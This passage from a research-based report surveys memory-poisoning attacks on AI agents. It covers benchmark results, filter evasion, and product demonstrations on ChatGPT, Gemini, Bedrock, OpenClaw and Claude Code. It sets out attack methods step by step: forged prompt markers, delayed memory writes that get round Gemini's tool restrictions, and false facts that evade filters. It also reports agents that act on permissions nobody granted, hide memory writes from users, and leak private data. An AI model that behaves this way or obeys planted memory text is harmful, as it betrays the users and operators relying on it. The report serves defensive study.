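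Seven models then wrote memories under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from the memory systems Mem0, LangMem, Graphiti and Letta. False upgrades occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. In the remaining one, the model saved none of the 350 claims that lacked the user's authority, so the absence of false upgrades does not indicate a safer design.

Elsewhere, too, omissions hid much of the problem. On average, the models left out 74.0% of these claims, upgraded 17.8% by storing them without their limits, and stored only 8.2% with their limits intact. About two thirds of the claims they stored had therefore lost their limits. When Zhan and colleagues told the models which passage to keep, the share of upgrades rose from 21.6% to 55.8%. Also telling them to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement reduced it to 9.9%.

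The next test gave seven models a stored claim without its source and a task that depended on it. They took the action in 50.3% of the cases where they should not have and in 49.4% of those where they should have. The similar rates are unsurprising because the stored text was the same in both sets of cases. When the text mentioned its source, the models still took 40.5% of the prohibited actions. Separate labels worked much better than mentioning the source in the text.

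The test used adapted instructions in a common setup, so it does not measure the commercial products. It also applies a strict policy under which no tool output can authorise an action, whereas a real company might trust its own calendar or staff directory.

### Permissions nobody granted

Memory most directly changes what an agent may do when it misstates the agent's permissions. In February 2026, an email agent lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting when the software compacted its context. It then deleted more than two hundred messages that the owner had only asked it to review. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) cite this case, which The San Francisco Standard reported, and study how such errors arise without an attacker.

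In their benchmark, one model, the writer, keeps notes on a company's changing permissions. A second model, the executor, sees only the notes and decides whether to carry out purchases, security measures or financial trades. Software compares the notes and the actions with a hidden record of the true permissions. For a request to take action *a*, false authority exists when

*A*(*S*, *a*) = 0 and *A*_M(*M*, *a*) = 1

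that is, when the true state *S* forbids the action but the memory *M* appears to allow it.

In one case, a manager lets a buyer spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a caterer, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, a purchasing database lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The database cannot grant permissions, but the writer adds that description to the stored permission. When someone requests $6,000 of reception refreshments, the executor places the order.

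Writers that read the whole history at once and stored permissions in structured records caused unauthorised actions for 0.8% of the forbidden requests. When writers kept structured records but updated them after each new part of the history, the rate was 27.7% overall and 45.9% in finance. Free text did better under repeated updates, at 14.9%, so the structured format did not protect the permissions. With repeated updates, an early error stays in the notes because the writer never sees the original history again.

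When the notes contained a false permission, the executor acted on it in 99.0% of trials. After Cerruti and colleagues replaced the notes with correct ones and changed nothing else, the executor acted as if it had that permission in one of 390 trials. The executor was following its memory, so making it more obedient would not have helped.

Some writers recorded a restatement of an old permission as a new grant. In a separate test, false permissions appeared for 0.5% of forbidden requests when nobody repeated the old permission, 17.5% with two repetitions and 13.4% with four. Other errors came from failed updates. If the writer produced an invalid entry when recording that a manager had withdrawn a permission, the software rejected the entry and kept the old notes.

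An agent's own activity can have a similar effect. When Cerruti and colleagues added a line about each of the executor's decisions to the history, the memory writers created 171 permission records that cited only these lines. When neutral messages were added instead, the memory writers created 4. The main effect on the agent's behaviour was a fall of 14.3 percentage points in legitimate actions, while unauthorised actions rose by less than three points.

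Rebuilding the notes from the full history after every three parts reduced unauthorised actions to an average of 4.3%. In a smaller test on purchasing, however, the rate was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading statements and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. The cases are synthetic, so the rates may not carry over to real companies. Rebuilding also requires the original history, which an agent that saves only its own summaries no longer has.

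## How often do the attacks succeed, and do prompt-injection filters stop them?

In experiments, the share of attacks that enter an agent's memory and then change what it does ranges from 0% to 100%. The rate depends on how freely the agent writes and loads memory, how well the attacker has prepared, and what the researchers count as success. Prompt-injection filters catch many planted commands but miss more than half of the attacks that look like ordinary content.

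### The MPBench test

Dash and colleagues built the MPBench benchmark to measure memory poisoning in OpenClaw and Hermes. It contains 3,240 attacks: 600 for each of five attack classes and 240 for harmful skills, which only Hermes can save. It also includes 2,997 benign cases to measure false alarms. Both agents ran the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, with their default prompts and memory settings.

Each attack case has two sessions. In the first, a user gives the agent an ordinary task, such as handling an email or reading a file, and the material includes the attacker's text. The researchers then inspect the agent's memory for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. The attacker does nothing between the sessions. In the second, a user asks about a related subject, and the researchers check whether the agent's answer or action reflects the planted entry.

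This gives two rates. Write success is the share of all cases in which the agent stored the attacker's instruction. Later influence is the share of those successful writes that affected the second session. The chance that the whole attack works is their product:

P(stored and influential) = P(stored) × P(influential | stored)

On average, attacks succeeded in writing to memory at a rate of 34.25% on OpenClaw and 66.67% on Hermes. Successful writes later influenced the agent at an average rate of 17.40% on OpenClaw and 64.70% on Hermes. These averages weight every attack class equally, and the rates differed widely between classes.

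| Attack class | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: influential once stored | OpenClaw: whole attack | Hermes: stored | Hermes: influential once stored | Hermes: whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 37% |
| Conditional command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70% |
| Repetition before compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59% |
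| False fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27% |
| False precedent | 31.67% | 11.72% | 4% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26% |
| Harmful skill | – | – | – | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36% |

An explicit command to remember something is both stored and later acted on in about 8% of cases on OpenClaw and 37% on Hermes. Measuring only how often commands are stored would be misleading. OpenClaw stored conditional commands almost four times as often as explicit ones but seldom acted on them later, so the two attacks succeeded about equally often.

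False facts, such as the bookkeeping agent's account number, passed both stages in about one case in 200 on OpenClaw and more than one in four on Hermes.

Because both agents used the same model, the gap must come mainly from the software around it. Hermes has a more permissive policy for saving information, and its low size limit makes compaction frequent. Its memory is also always in the system prompt, so a poisoned entry reaches the model without a search. Dash and colleagues write that OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the agent calls a search tool, but OpenClaw also loads its main memory files automatically. The researchers also did not vary these settings one at a time, so the experiment does not show how much each contributes.

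Success rates in real use could be higher or lower. In the email, Slack and web-browsing cases, MPBench places the attacker's text next to the user's request in a labelled block and instructs the agent to treat it as untrusted. A deployed agent would fetch such text with a tool, perhaps without any warning. A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded. Dash and colleagues checked a random sample by hand and report that people agreed with the judge, but they do not say how often. The test used only one model, so it does not show how a stronger or more cautious model would behave in the same software.

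### Four filters

A prompt-injection filter inspects or cleans outside text before the agent acts on it. Memory poisoning arrives in the same emails and web pages that these filters check, so a developer might expect an existing filter to stop it. Dash and colleagues tested four unmodified filters, then retrained or adapted three of them for memory poisoning and tested those again. The table separates strong-signal attacks, such as planted commands, from weak-signal ones, such as false facts.

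| Filter | All attacks detected | Strong-signal attacks detected | Weak-signal attacks detected | False alarms on benign text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 48.33% | 46.66% | 5.33% |
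| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 72.78% | 43.33% | 8.67% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 74.45% | 42.34% | 2.67% |

PromptArmor, which uses a large language model to examine the text, had the best balance between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. PIGuard, a much smaller classifier, rarely raised a false alarm but missed most attacks. DataFilter flagged benign text more than twice as often as poisoned text, so in this test an alarm from it was evidence that the text was safe.

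PromptArmor's overall detection rate depends on the mix of attacks. The figures are consistent with a test in which about 60% of the attacks had a strong signal. An attacker who knows about the filter can use a false statement instead of a command, and PromptArmor detects 42.5% of such attacks.

Dash and colleagues conclude that retraining brings no meaningful improvement. That seems too harsh for CommandSans, whose false alarm rate fell from 45% to under 9% while its detection rate rose. Retraining also more than doubled PIGuard's detection of weak-signal attacks, but produced many more false alarms. Every retrained filter still missed more than half of the weak-signal attacks. Dash and colleagues think the reason is structural, because the harm in a plausible statement becomes apparent only when someone asks what the agent is authorised to store and act on.

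The false-alarm rates are less precise than the reported decimals imply. Dash and colleagues give no sample size for the filter tests, but most of the percentages fit about 300 attacks and 300 benign items. If so, PromptArmor's 1% represents three false alarms, and its true rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 3%. PromptArmor also ran on Llama 3.1 70B, which the researchers used to write the test cases, so it may be less accurate on real email.

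### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

Whether a filter is practical also depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 items and an attacker has poisoned 10 of them. With PromptArmor's rates of 67.67% detection and 1% false alarms, the filter would produce:

- about 7 alarms for poisoned items (0.6767 × 10)
- about 100 alarms for harmless items (0.01 × 9,990)
- about 3 poisoned items with no alarm

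Only about 6% of the alarms would be correct. In general, if *p* is the share of items that are poisoned, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The same filter would look far more reliable in a test with equal numbers of poisoned and harmless items, because almost 99% of its alarms would be correct. When one item in 1,000 is poisoned, the filter would have to flag no more than about one harmless item in 1,500 for half of its alarms to be correct.

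The effect of false alarms depends on what happens to flagged items. If the software keeps them out of memory, the agent loses 1% of its harmless material, which many users might accept. If a person has to review every alarm, they read about 107 items to find 7 attacks, and may start approving items without much thought. If all 10 attacks are false statements with a weak signal, the filter catches only about 4 of them and still raises 100 false alarms.

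An attack that gets past a filter succeeds only if the agent stores the missed item and uses it later. Multiplying the 3 misses by the MPBench success rates would not reliably estimate how many attacks succeed, because those that escape a filter may be more or less likely than others to enter memory, and the experiment did not run the filters and the agents together.

### Better-prepared attackers

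The cases in MPBench come from general templates and were not refined against the agents. In three other studies, the attacker prepares more. Zhang and colleagues tested their email attack, MemGhost. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tests GhostWriter, which uses calendar invitations as well as email. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies emails that plant an instruction in memory that takes effect when the user mentions something private.

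| Study | What the attacker can do and knows | What counts as success | Main result without added defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | Places text where the agent will read it; does not know the model or the memory's contents | The agent stores the instruction; later influence measured separately | 34% stored on OpenClaw, 67% on Hermes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sends one email after practising on an imitation agent; does not know the victim's model | The agent stores the false memory, hides this from the user and later acts on it | 87.5% with GPT-5.4, 71.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
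| Torres and colleagues | Sends an email or invitation; may know the user's colleagues and projects | Storage and later activation measured separately | About 98% stored, about 60% activated |
| Piet and colleagues | Sends one email; knows the system prompt, tools and type of memory | The agent sends the user's private information to the attacker | 15% to 100%, depending on the model and memory |

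These percentages can't be used to rank the attacks because they measure different things. They also come from tests of models released before July 2026, so they don't show how agents with newer models behave.

### MemGhost and the value of practice

Zhang and colleagues used a real email server and put one malicious email among harmless ones in the user's inbox. The attacker gets only one attempt, so the researchers first trained a language model to write such emails. They tried its drafts on an imitation agent and scored them on whether the agent stored the false memory and whether its reply revealed the attack. They used 52 of their 108 cases for training and the remaining 56 for testing.

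The 87.5% success rate for OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 comes from scheduled inbox checks with no user present. When a user asked the agent to check the inbox, 75.0% of the attacks succeeded. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 71.4% in scheduled checks and 48.2% when a user asked.

Five hand-written prompt-injection techniques never succeeded against either model. A developer who tested only those would have concluded that both agents were safe. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, the simplest hand-written attack succeeded in 25.0% of scheduled checks and MemGhost in 80.4%. Against the newer model, the simple attack never succeeded, but MemGhost's success rate was only nine percentage points lower.

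Refining the attack also nearly removed the difference in success rates between OpenClaw and Hermes. With GPT-5.4, MemGhost succeeded in 82.1% of scheduled checks on Hermes, close to its rate on OpenClaw. OpenClaw's more conservative memory may therefore protect against generic attacks but do little against one refined on a similar agent.

Existing defences had mixed results. DataSentinel, which examines incoming emails, missed 91.59% of the attacks. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside data, still stored the false memory in 49.07% of cases. AgentDoG, which reviews everything the agent did, missed 93.46% of attacks on OpenClaw but 40.38% in Anthropic's Claude Code SDK. Zhang and colleagues believe the emails make the hidden memory write look like a sensible part of the task, which removes the signs these defences rely on.

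Zhang and colleagues exposed the attack more effectively by adding a sentence in which the user asked the agent to report what it had checked and which actions it had taken. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, complete success fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. But the agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, and the memory affected later behaviour in 48.2%. The request mainly made the agent less likely to hide the write, so it helps only if the user reads the reply and deletes the entry. It cannot help in the same way when the agent checks the inbox by itself and sends the user no report.

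### GhostWriter and polite wording

Torres and colleagues tested five memory systems, including Mem0, in office assistants running on four models. Each assistant first processed five simulated days of emails and meetings, so its memory was not empty when the attacks began. The researchers then ran each of 16 attack scenarios five times.

The storage rate was as high as 98% mainly because most of these memory systems automatically save something from every interaction. An attacker's email therefore enters memory unless the system loses the part the attack depends on while rewriting it. The activation rate, which is a better measure of the danger, averaged about 60%. It was lowest, at 28%, for ExpeL running on the small model Llama 3.1 8B. ExpeL stores examples of earlier tasks, and Torres and colleagues suggest that models treat an example as less authoritative than a fact.

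Each scenario came in a directive version, which gave firm orders, and a descriptive version, which stated false facts or made polite requests. PromptArmor, this time using ChatGPT, detected 85% of the directive versions but 6% of the descriptive ones. DataFilter detected no attacks of either kind. PromptArmor's 85% nearly matches its 84% on strong-signal attacks in MPBench, but its 6% is far below its 42.5% on weak-signal attacks. Differences in the attacks' wording or in the model inside the filter could explain the gap.

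The descriptive attacks are also relevant to whether a false statement can work without an instruction. In the paper's main illustration, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed, and the agent later sends the colleague's mail to the attacker. This is nearly the same as the bookkeeping example, with an email address in place of an account number. However, the results combine such statements with polite requests, so they do not give a success rate for false statements alone.

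Torres and colleagues also propose a defence, AM-Sentry. It has a language model assess each entry before storage and can add a second check, called a retrieval screen, when the agent retrieves an entry. The middle of its three storage policies scores an entry from 0 to 1 on four properties: usefulness *u*, reliability *r*, trust in its origin *o*, and type *t*, where an instruction scores 1 and a fact 0. The software then calculates

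*U* = 0.6*u* + 0.4*r* and *V* = *t*(1 − *o*)

and stores the entry if *U* is above 0.4 and *V*, its estimate of vulnerability, is below 0.6. An instruction from an untrusted email, with an origin score of 0.2, gets *V* = 0.8, so the software rejects it. But if the model classes the false account number as a fact, *V* is zero whatever the source. If it also considers the number essential, *U* is at least 0.6 even with a reliability of zero, and the software stores it. This policy still let through at least 70% of the descriptive attacks on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

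The strictest policy rejects any entry that the model judges could harmfully change the agent's behaviour. The model then weighs six other criteria, including the entry's source and whether it contradicts existing memories, and a second model checks whether the attacker's text has manipulated the first. Under this policy, the three stronger models stored an average of 15% of descriptive attacks. Llama handled the long checklist poorly and still stored 77%. When the retrieval screen was added, complete attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time on the three stronger models and 20% on Llama.

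AM-Sentry made the agent's answers only slightly less accurate in the test. With the memory system A-Mem, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the answers matched reference answers fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on most models. The questions included legitimate changes, such as extended deadlines, so a policy that rejected every update should have lowered the score more. However, the test used a simulated week, and Torres and colleagues chose the weights in the formulas by intuition. Their attackers also knew nothing about the defence, which is a serious limitation given the MemGhost results, because an attacker who could practise against AM-Sentry might do much better.

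### Trojan Hippo and the cost of stronger defences

Piet and colleagues assume a better-informed attacker. They used software that repeatedly rewrites an attack email, tries it on a test agent and keeps the better versions. An attack succeeds if the user later brings up money, health, a legal matter, taxes or identity documents and the agent then emails the user's private details to the attacker. They refined each attack on one case and tested it on four others with different names and wording. With five topics, that gives only 20 test cases for each combination of model and memory.

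With 100 harmless sessions between the malicious email and the private conversation, Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked the information in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of memory. GPT-5-mini leaked it in 15% of cases with a list of memories that the agent edits itself, 60% with a running conversation history, 80% with searchable pieces of old conversations and 85% with Mem0. Piet and colleagues also tried the emails refined for GPT-5-mini, unchanged, on the larger GPT-5. The emails worked in 70% of cases with searchable conversations and in none with Mem0. The researchers expect emails refined against GPT-5 to succeed more often, but did not test this because of the cost.

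A filter for tool outputs has little chance of stopping the attack in the later session, because by then the attacker's text is usually in the system prompt with the agent's other memories. Models are trained to trust the system prompt.

Piet and colleagues therefore tested four restrictions on memory and tools. They measured utility as the share of harmless tasks the agent completed, averaged over seven task types. Without any restrictions, the attack succeeded 85% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro with searchable conversations, and utility was 99%.

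- Storing only the user's messages reduced attack success to 5% and utility to 89%. The agent could no longer reliably recall its own earlier answers, such as a study plan it had proposed.
- Blocking all memory writes after the agent had read the inbox in a session also reduced attack success to 5%, but utility fell to 71%.
- Cutting stored pieces to 80 characters left utility at 89%, but the attack still worked in 30% of cases because a short enough instruction fits.
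- Tracking untrusted content and blocking all outgoing email in any session that had touched it reduced attack success to 0% and utility to 71%.

In both cases where utility was 71%, two of the seven types of task stopped working while the others were largely unaffected. To show such failures, Piet and colleagues also report the harmonic mean, a kind of average that drops to zero when any score is zero. By that measure, both restrictions had a utility of 0. A user who only wants inbox summaries may notice no loss, but one who wants the agent to read an email and answer it loses the main function.

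Only the last restriction comes with a proof. If reading a tainted memory always blocks outgoing email, the attacker's instruction cannot make the agent send anything by email. The proof depends on the software labelling every untrusted source and controlling every tool that can send data. It covers only leaks, so the restriction would not stop the agent from giving its user a false answer based on a poisoned memory.

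AM-Sentry's much smaller loss of utility does not show that it is a better defence, because the two studies ran different tests. Torres and colleagues measured how well the agent answered questions and chose tools during a simulated week, and they tested attackers who had not adapted. Piet and colleagues looked for types of task that failed altogether, and they tested attackers who refined their emails against each defence.

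### MINJA and the effect of older memories

Some earlier results came from conditions that were easier for the attacker. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, an attack on agents whose users share one memory. The attacker is an ordinary user who asks a series of questions that lead the agent to save misleading examples. When another user later asks about one patient, the agent might return a different patient's data. Although no outside web page or email is involved, the agent is again a confused deputy, because the attacker is allowed to talk to it but not to decide what it tells other users.

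MINJA stored its records in 98.2% of attempts and later misled the agent in 76.8%, across GPT-4 and GPT-4o agents for health records, shopping and general questions. The health-record agent began with only four harmless records and the others with none, though other users asked harmless questions during the attack.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether correct records already in memory make the attack harder. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded in 62% of trials on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on Llama 3.1 8B. With six correct records already stored, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to 6.67% and 0%. The agent retrieved the three records most similar to a new question, and the correct ones often displaced the attacker's. When it retrieved ten records, the success rates rose to 38% and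 27.27%.

Sunil and colleagues infer from this that the attack would be very difficult in a real hospital system with millions of records. But they tested only one pair of patients and two small, older models, and a million records about other patients might not crowd out a false record about the targeted patient. Dong and colleagues' results also vary by dataset. As the number of harmless questions grew from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one health-record dataset but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on another, and it barely changed in the shopping test.

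Sunil and colleagues also tried a defence that gives each proposed memory a trust score, based partly on a language model's assessment. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 proposed entries, which kept the memory safe but left it with nothing stored. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries, each with a perfect score, and 54 of them were poisoned. Checking the scores again at retrieval would not have helped, since poisoned and harmless entries had the same score.

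More recent tests usually begin with a fuller memory. *MemPoison* (2026), for example, starts with 2,000 harmless entries. In the Trojan Hippo experiments, the success rate with Gemini 3.1 Pro did not decline steadily over 100 harmless sessions, but it depended heavily on their order. Piet and colleagues shuffled the sessions 20 times for the agent that kept a running conversation history. The attack succeeded in every test case in 14 of the runs and much less often in the other six. Older memories can therefore protect a user by chance, when they displace or outweigh the poisoned entry, but a developer cannot rely on this.

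## Has this happened in real products?

Security researchers have planted false or harmful entries in the memory of ChatGPT, Gemini, an Amazon Bedrock agent and Claude Code. Companies have also tried to plant favourable entries about themselves in the memory of ordinary users' assistants. None of the cases below has a confirmed victim.

These cases offer three grades of evidence:

- **Demonstration:** a researcher carries out the attack on their own account or test system.
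- **Attempt observed in use:** someone tries the attack on people who have not agreed to it.
- **Confirmed harm:** an identified victim loses money, data or something else of value because of the stored entry.

Dash and colleagues refer to the Gemini, Bedrock and Microsoft cases together as real-world incidents, but the first two are demonstrations.

| Case | Input | Where the entry ends up | Grade |
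|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2024 | A web page or document | Saved memories | Demonstration |
| Gemini, 2025 | A document and the user's reply | Saved facts about the user | Demonstration |
| Amazon Bedrock agent, 2025 | A web page | Session summaries | Demonstration |
| OpenClaw add-ons, February 2026 | An add-on's installer or instructions | Files that OpenClaw reads regularly | Between demonstration and attempt |
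| Promotional links, February 2026 | A link that fills in a prompt | Saved memories of several assistants | Attempt observed in use |
| Claude Code, 2026 | A software package | Memory files and settings | Demonstration |
| Malicious instruction file, October 2026 | A file in the Downloads folder | The file itself | Attempt observed in use |

### ChatGPT

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, combined two weaknesses in ChatGPT. A web page could make ChatGPT save a memory, and the macOS app could load an image from an attacker's server. The image's address could contain text from the conversation, so loading the image sent that text to the attacker.

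Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes the full attack. The user asks ChatGPT to look at an untrusted page, and instructions on the page lead it to save a memory. The memory contains an instruction to put the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies into image addresses. Because new conversations include the saved memories, the attacker keeps receiving what the user types. The image can be invisible, so the user may notice nothing, but the entry appears in the list of saved memories, where the user can delete it.

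Rehberger reported the image weakness in April 2023. In December, OpenAI added a check on image addresses, but only to the web version. In May 2024, Rehberger reported that a web page could plant memories. OpenAI closed that report as a model safety issue, not a security concern, similar to how OpenClaw's developers treat prompt injection. He sent a demonstration of the full attack in June, and OpenAI fixed the leak in the macOS app in September.

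The fix did not stop web pages from saving memories. In *ZombieAgent*, a later demonstration by the security company Radware, instructions in a file shared with ChatGPT entered its memory and made it leak data before answering each question.

### Gemini

Rehberger found that Google's assistant Gemini generally would not use sensitive tools, including its memory tool, while processing untrusted material. He got around this by delaying the memory write until the user replied.

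In *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, published on Embrace The Red, Rehberger uploaded a document about Albert Einstein that contained hidden instructions and asked Gemini for a summary. The instructions made Gemini write in its summary that it should save certain details about the user if they replied with a word such as "yes" or "no". The summary ended by asking whether the user wanted to learn more. When Rehberger answered "yes", Gemini saved that he was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat.

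The conditional commands in MPBench use the same method. The user did say "yes", but to a different question. A defence that checks only who sent the latest message would therefore allow the write. In an earlier Embrace The Red post, *Google Gemini*, Rehberger used the term "confused deputy" for a similar problem, in which an email causes the assistant to call a tool.

An attentive user could have caught the attack, because the condition was visible in the summary and Gemini displayed a notice whenever it used the memory tool. Google rated the likelihood and impact as low. Rehberger agreed that the attack relied on tricking the user into continuing the conversation, but argued that the effect on an individual could still be significant. He mentioned no fix in his post, only that Google might still make one.

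According to the technology news site Techzine, Google responded to earlier data leaks by restricting the links Gemini could display, but did not solve the underlying injection problem. OpenAI made much the same choice with ChatGPT.

### An agent on Amazon Bedrock

Companies can use Amazon Bedrock to build their own agents. If they turn on memory, a model summarises each session, and Bedrock adds the summary to the system instructions of later sessions. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, published *When AI Remembers Too Much*, which shows how a web page can affect that summary.

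The researchers built a travel assistant with Amazon's default prompts and had a test user ask it to read a guide to national parks. The page contained hidden instructions for the model that would later write the summary. The instructions had nothing to do with the user's question, so the assistant answered normally.

When the session ended, the summarising model received the conversation enclosed in opening and closing markers. The conversation included the web page, which contained a forged closing marker followed by the attacker's instructions, so those instructions looked like part of Amazon's directions to the model. Amazon's default prompt also included an instruction never to forget any detail. The model put the attacker's instructions into the summary as an invented "validation goal".

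The user returned several days later to book a trip. The assistant made the booking, but it also sent the details to the attacker's server by putting them in a web address and requesting it. The user saw neither the memory write nor the leak in the chat. A developer could have found them in Bedrock's optional logs.

Unit 42 does not consider this a vulnerability in Bedrock and reports no change to the service. It ran the demonstration with Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's optional filter, turned off. Amazon replied that Guardrails' policy against prompt attacks provides effective protection. That is plausible for this attack, since a filter can recognise patterns such as forged markers and hidden commands. Amazon's reply is less reassuring for plain false statements, which filters often miss. Unit 42 gives no results with Guardrails on, and the demonstration does not show how many companies run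 agents without it.

### OpenClaw add-ons

OpenClaw users can install add-ons published by other people. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) examines several, including devinism, which is billed as an AI religion and a harmless demonstration of how ideas spread between agents. Users who follow its instructions run an installer that adds reminders to `SOUL.md` and `AGENTS.md`, two files that OpenClaw loads every time it runs. Deleting the add-on may leave those reminders in place.

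The installer's stated purpose is to make the add-on persist, so some users may have known what they were agreeing to. Another add-on, wake-up, tells the agent to recommend it to others and to process a file every four hours, which keeps the agent in contact with an outside server for new instructions. VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, says wake-up looks like an art project or social experiment. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 OpenClaw add-ons, lists what appears to be the same add-on among 49 likely malicious ones because it poisons the agent's memory.

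The two assessments differ on intent, which partly determines whether this counts as an attack. But a dishonest developer could use the same method to weaken an agent's safety rules. VirusTotal advises treating changes to these files like changes to code, though it identifies no victim of either add-on.

### Promotional links

The strongest evidence of memory poisoning in everyday use comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) spent 60 days reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to influence an assistant's memory. The companies came from more than a dozen industries, including finance and health, and one was a security vendor.

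Many of the links sat behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt that asked it to summarize a page and to remember the company, for example as a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts included whole passages of advertising. Website owners could get ready-made code for these buttons, and its makers promoted it as a way to be cited more often by AI.

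A user can see the full prompt in the link's address or in the assistant's input field, and many assistants let people view their saved memories. Someone who only wants a summary has little reason to look. The prompt also reaches the assistant as if the user had typed it, so a defence that treats only web pages and tool outputs as untrusted would miss it.

Microsoft observed these attempts in use but reports no confirmed harm. It does not say how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the entries, or whether any later recommendation changed. Its examples of serious harm are hypothetical, such as a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions because of a biased recommendation. The count covers only email traffic, so it does not measure how common the buttons are on the web.

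Microsoft says the prompts' success varied between assistants and over time. It has added protections to its own assistant, Copilot, and could no longer reproduce several behaviours people had reported earlier. Even a promotional entry that does little harm by itself could help a later attacker. If an assistant's memory lists a website as trusted, the assistant may also treat a stranger's comment on that site as reliable.

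### Claude Code

Cisco researchers Idan Habler and Amy Chang found a way to take over the memory of Anthropic's Claude Code. In their attack, the user asks the agent to set up a software project from an untrusted source. Claude offers to install the packages the project needs, and the user approves.

The package manager, npm, allows packages to run their own code during installation. In the demonstration, this code made three changes:

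- It overwrote the memory files of every project on the computer.
- It changed a settings file so that the attacker's text entered the conversation before every prompt.
- It changed the configuration of the command line so that Claude Code would start with memory on, even if the user had turned it off.

The version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of the memory files into the system prompt. The researchers then asked Claude where to store an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to a service. Claude recommended saving it in the project's shared source code and gave no security warning. The user had approved the installation but was never asked to approve a change to memory.

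Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, Habler calls Cisco's finding MemoryTrap and describes the change as the right fix for that attack path. The change gives a poisoned entry less authority but does not stop a package from writing one. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the computer's user and deliberately allows scripts running as that user to change settings and memories. It considers users responsible for checking the packages they install.

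MemoryTrap is only partly a case of an agent acting as a confused deputy. Claude suggested the installation, but the package's code wrote to the memory files directly, with the user's account permissions. A check on what the model saves would not have stopped those writes.

Habler told Help Net Security that a poisoned memory might also spread to other users or to subagents, which do part of the main agent's work. Cisco's demonstration covers only one user's computer, but the poisoned memory affected every project there and survived a restart.

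### A malicious file on a customer's computer

TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes a more clearly criminal attempt from October 2026. The security company Forever Security found an `AGENTS.md` file in a customer's Downloads folder. Coding agents treat files with this name as instructions. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions to install malware and steal session tokens, which can give an attacker access to accounts.

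Forever Security says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. The company does not know how the file arrived, but suspects a compromised website delivered it through the browser. It reproduced the attack on OpenAI's Codex and on Claude Code. It believes neither vendor has a bug to patch, because the agents are designed to follow such files.

The file works much like a poisoned memory because it stays on the computer, where later sessions can read it. But the agent did not save it, so the attacker did not need the agent's write permission.

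### How widely attackers use the technique

SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* summarises a roundup of AI security incidents disclosed in the third quarter of 2026. None of its three main incidents involved an agent saving a false memory. The closest was a pair of malware waves in May and June that exploited the configuration files of coding assistants, including Claude Code and Cursor, giving the malware opportunities to keep running. OpenAI confirmed that the first wave compromised two employees' devices and stole some credentials, but the article does not link the theft to anything an assistant had stored.

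In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, O'Flaherty (2026) reports that David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at Conscia, said in November that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning broadly and that the examples came mainly from researchers. Microsoft had written in February that the technique already seemed widespread. The two assessments are compatible if "attackers" means criminals, because every case Microsoft found involved a real business promoting itself.

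No victims have been confirmed, which may be partly because the harm is hard to recognise. If the bookkeeping agent paid a false account, the company would probably investigate the invoice and its email before looking at a note the agent had saved weeks earlier. A user who receives a biased recommendation may never suspect anything.

However, several of the companies that published these findings sell security products, so they would have good reason to publicise a confirmed victim. They describe only demonstrations and attempts, which is some evidence that serious harm was still rare, although they may keep customers' cases confidential.

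## How does staging evidence before publication work?

In most of the product demonstrations, a false entry could affect later conversations as soon as the agent or its software saved it. With evidence-first staging, the agent may propose an entry together with a copy of what it read, but the entry joins trusted memory only when a party with separate publishing rights publishes it.

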